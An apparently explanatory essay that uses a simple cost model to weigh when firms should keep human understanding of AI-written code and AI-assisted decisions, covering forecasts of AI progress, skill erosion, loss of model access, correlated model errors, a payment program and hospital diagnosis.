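People have also been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and four had failed, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so this is not a fair sample. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. By 1985, the kind of AI Simon helped found had stalled.

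### A simple cost model

In this example, with illustrative numbers, an AI agent has just finished a module, one part of a larger program. An engineer could learn how it works now in one day. There is a 50% chance that the module must change later. If nobody understands it by then, and no model can make the change unaided, rebuilding the lost understanding will take four days.

Let p be the chance that a future model can make the change unaided. The expected cost of not understanding the module now is

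0.5 × (1 − p) × 4

Understanding it now pays when this is more than 1, which means when p is below 0.5.

Suppose p is 0.3 if progress stalls, which makes the expected cost of leaving the module unread 1.4, and 0.8 if progress continues, which makes it 0.4. A firm that doesn't know which to expect can average the two values of p, weighting them by the chance of a stall, s. The average is 0.8 − 0.5s, which is below 0.5 only when s is above 0.6. Understanding this module now is therefore worthwhile only if a stall is more than 60% likely, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support a figure that high for the next year or two.

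Other modules give very different answers under the same two values of p.

| Chance that the module must change | Cost of rebuilding understanding | Understanding now pays if the chance of a stall is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | above 60% |
| 0.9 | 4 | above 16% |
| 0.5 | 10 | above zero |
| 0.2 | 4 | never high enough |

A firm can often estimate the first two columns from its own records. For many modules, those estimates will be enough to decide how much understanding to keep, whatever the firm believes about the future of AI.

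### Adding harm that only an understanding reviewer would prevent

So far the model counts only the cost of making changes. The module may also contain a fault that does harm before anyone knows that it needs changing. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a harm, costing H, that only a reviewer with a working understanding of the module would prevent. Understanding now pays when

0.5 × (1 − p) × 4 + 0.01 × H > 1

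At p = 0.8, the first term is 0.4, so H must be more than 60. Understanding is worth keeping when the harm would be more than 60 times as great as the effort of keeping it.

As models improve, p approaches 1 and the first term approaches 0, but the second term does not depend on p. Even if future models can make every change that anyone requests, understanding is still worthwhile once the harm exceeds 100 times the cost of understanding. Somebody has to notice that a change is needed before anyone can ask a model to make it. In the payment program, nobody would have asked for a repair until the suppliers had been paid twice.

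Better models should lower the 1% chance by writing fewer faults and finding more of them. If it fell to 0.1%, the harm, H, would have to exceed 600 times the cost at p = 0.8, or 1,000 times at p = 1. But H may rise as firms delegate more consequential work, so the second term may not shrink.

Better models may also make code easier to understand, since an engineer can ask them to explain it. If that halved the cost of understanding to 0.5, a harm of 10, rather than 60, would be enough at p = 0.8. Progress in AI can therefore be a reason to understand more of what AI makes, if the explanations are right.

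### What each expectation implies

People need to understand AI-assisted work to maintain it, to detect errors, and to keep control of what AI systems do. These three needs change in different ways as models improve.

| Expectation | Maintenance | Error detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | High for any code that is likely to change, because people must make the changes that models can't | Steady, because models go on making familiar kinds of mistake | Moderate, because people have time to learn how the systems behave |
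| Steady progress | Falling, except where a change can't wait or rebuilding would be very costly | Lower for routine work, but high where rare mistakes would do great harm | Rising as firms delegate more |
| Acceleration | Low for most code | High for stating requirements and finding independent checks, because few people can judge the work directly | Highest, because systems change faster than people can study them |

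The forecast matters most in the maintenance column. A firm that expects a stall should learn its code, while one that expects acceleration can leave much of it unread. In the other two columns, understanding is valuable under every forecast, although the focus shifts from the code towards its requirements and the systems that write it. A firm that can't choose between the forecasts can start with the parts of its work where a hidden mistake would be expensive, because understanding those is worthwhile under all three.

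### Skills are slow to rebuild

The rebuilding cost of 4 holds only if the firm still has engineers who can do the rebuilding. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models what happens when they lose the skill. People in the model work either alone or with AI. Practice raises their skill towards 1, reliance on AI lets it decay towards 0, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1.

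A group of experts will not adopt AI-assisted work if it is worth 0.6. But if AI becomes better than the experts for a while and everyone adopts it, the group keeps using it even after its value falls back to 0.6. Anyone who tries working alone again starts with almost no skill and does worse than the AI users, so few others follow, and the person may give up before the skill comes back. At the paper's default settings, the group returns to working alone only if the value of AI falls below about 0.32, or about 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. How fast they lost the skill doesn't affect this threshold.

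Lambiotte's model shows how a group could get stuck, but it doesn't show that firms will, because people in the model look only at present results, whereas a firm can plan ahead. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model, in which the loss is irreversible past a critical threshold. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), the trap disappears if people keep enough practice while they work with AI, although in some fields relearning may get harder after long disuse.

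In the cost model, lost skill increases the time needed to rebuild understanding of a module. If that time rose from 4 days to 10, any chance of a stall would justify understanding the module now. A stall would also affect every module at once. If progress continued, a firm with 100 unread modules would expect to rebuild its understanding of 10, which would take 40 days of work. After a stall, it would have to rebuild its understanding of 35, which would take 140 days, and other firms would be looking for the same engineers.

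Staff also leave. If there is a one-in-four chance that the engineer who studied the module will leave before the firm needs to change it, understanding it now is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.33. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) analyse this problem in *Managing the Human Fallback*. A firm that trains people can't keep all of the benefit, but they find that this doesn't always discourage training, since workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills and may choose a firm for that reason.

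### Access to a model can end overnight

The model also assumes that the firm will be able to use a future AI system. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

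The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request, so a firm that wanted the newest models could not simply have switched to a competitor.

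Such an interruption hardly matters for work that can wait. If the newest model could make a change with a probability of 0.8, an older one with a probability of 0.5, and the newest is unavailable 5% of the time, the overall probability of success falls only from 0.8 to 0.785. But if the change is an urgent repair and the newest model is unavailable that evening, the firm has only the older model and its own staff. An older model, a second supplier or a downloaded model is a cheap precaution, and so is an employee who can do the urgent part by hand.

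### Different models can make the same mistakes

Many firms will ask a second model to check the first, but models' mistakes are not independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two models each miss 10% of faults in code, both would miss only 1% if their misses were independent. If their misses were as strongly correlated as the forecasting errors, both would miss about 8%, and the second model would add very little.

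The 8% figure is only a rough illustration, because forecasting differs from code review and newer models have replaced these three. Other evidence suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability rose. A person who understands the work is useful partly because they make different mistakes than models do. That advantage shrinks if the person learns about the work only from the model's explanation.

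### A prototype

Suppose the firm wants to find out whether suppliers would use a chat tool to ask about their invoices. It plans a month-long trial with five suppliers, and the tool can't move money. The chance that anyone will need to change this version is perhaps 0.2, so the expected cost of leaving it unread is 0.8 × (1 − p), which is below 1 for every value of p. The firm should leave this version unread even if it is sure that progress has stopped.

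Graham thinks founders should worry less about technical debt than about "learning debt", the time they lose by perfecting something before they know whether anyone wants it. At both of his companies, developers later rebuilt major parts of his first version around what had worked. But a prototype can become the product without anyone deciding that it should, so the firm should redo the calculation before it connects the tool to its accounts or offers it to every supplier.

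### The payment program

The function that sends the payments is almost certain to change, because banks change their rules. With a 0.9 chance of a change and p at 0.8, the expected cost of leaving it unread, before counting any harm, is 0.72 times the cost of understanding it now. At a 1% chance of harm, understanding it is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 28 times that cost. If an engineer needs two days at $1,000 a day, the threshold is $56,000. Thirty duplicate payments of $5,000 come to $150,000, so the firm would lose $56,000 if suppliers failed to return a little over a third of the money. For the page that shows last month's total, the same calculation would favor leaving the code unread.

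The firm should also look for protection that takes less work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check or lacks the authority to stop anything. Here, the finance manager saw too little and the accountant arrived too late. The program could pause whenever it is about to pay a supplier more in total than the supplier's invoices add up to, and show the manager both figures. The manager could compare them in seconds, and would need to do so only on the rare nights when something was wrong. This check would reduce the harm that only a reviewer who understands the program could prevent.

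Losing access to a model would affect this program less than it would affect an AI agent doing the same job. The finished program needs no model to run, so it would have kept paying suppliers on the night of 12 June, while an agent running on Fable 5 would have stopped. A firm that uses an agent therefore has more reason to have its treasurer practise paying by hand.

### A medical decision

In a hospital where AI suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides, later maintenance hardly matters, because a better model next year can't undo this year's wrong treatment. Nearly all the value of the doctor's understanding comes from catching errors before treatment, and a missed cancer does far more than 100 times as much harm as losing the ten minutes a doctor might spend on the case.

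However, the 1% in the model stands for harm that the doctor would prevent. Suppose doctors correct 10 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 cases but change 6 right ones to wrong ones. The net benefit is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, so a mistake must cost more than 250 times as much as the review for the review to be worthwhile. If they instead change 12 right diagnoses to wrong ones, the review does more harm than good, and the net harm grows with the stakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people largely can't do the oversight these policies require and that the policies create a false sense of security.

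The hospital therefore needs to know how good its doctors are at judging the AI's answers, which may be a different skill from making a diagnosis alone. It could add past cases with known outcomes to the doctors' training, include some wrong AI suggestions, and count how many errors the doctors catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. Singh and colleagues list ways for institutions to maintain the skill, such as requiring staff to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or having them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Committing first also keeps the doctor's mistakes more independent of the model's.

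A hospital that counts only its own costs will review too little, because it pays for the doctor's time while the patient bears most of the harm from mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats liability and insurance as factors that help determine how much an organisation can spend on verification. If the hospital has to pay for mistakes that a competent review would have caught, it will choose an amount of review closer to what the patient would want.
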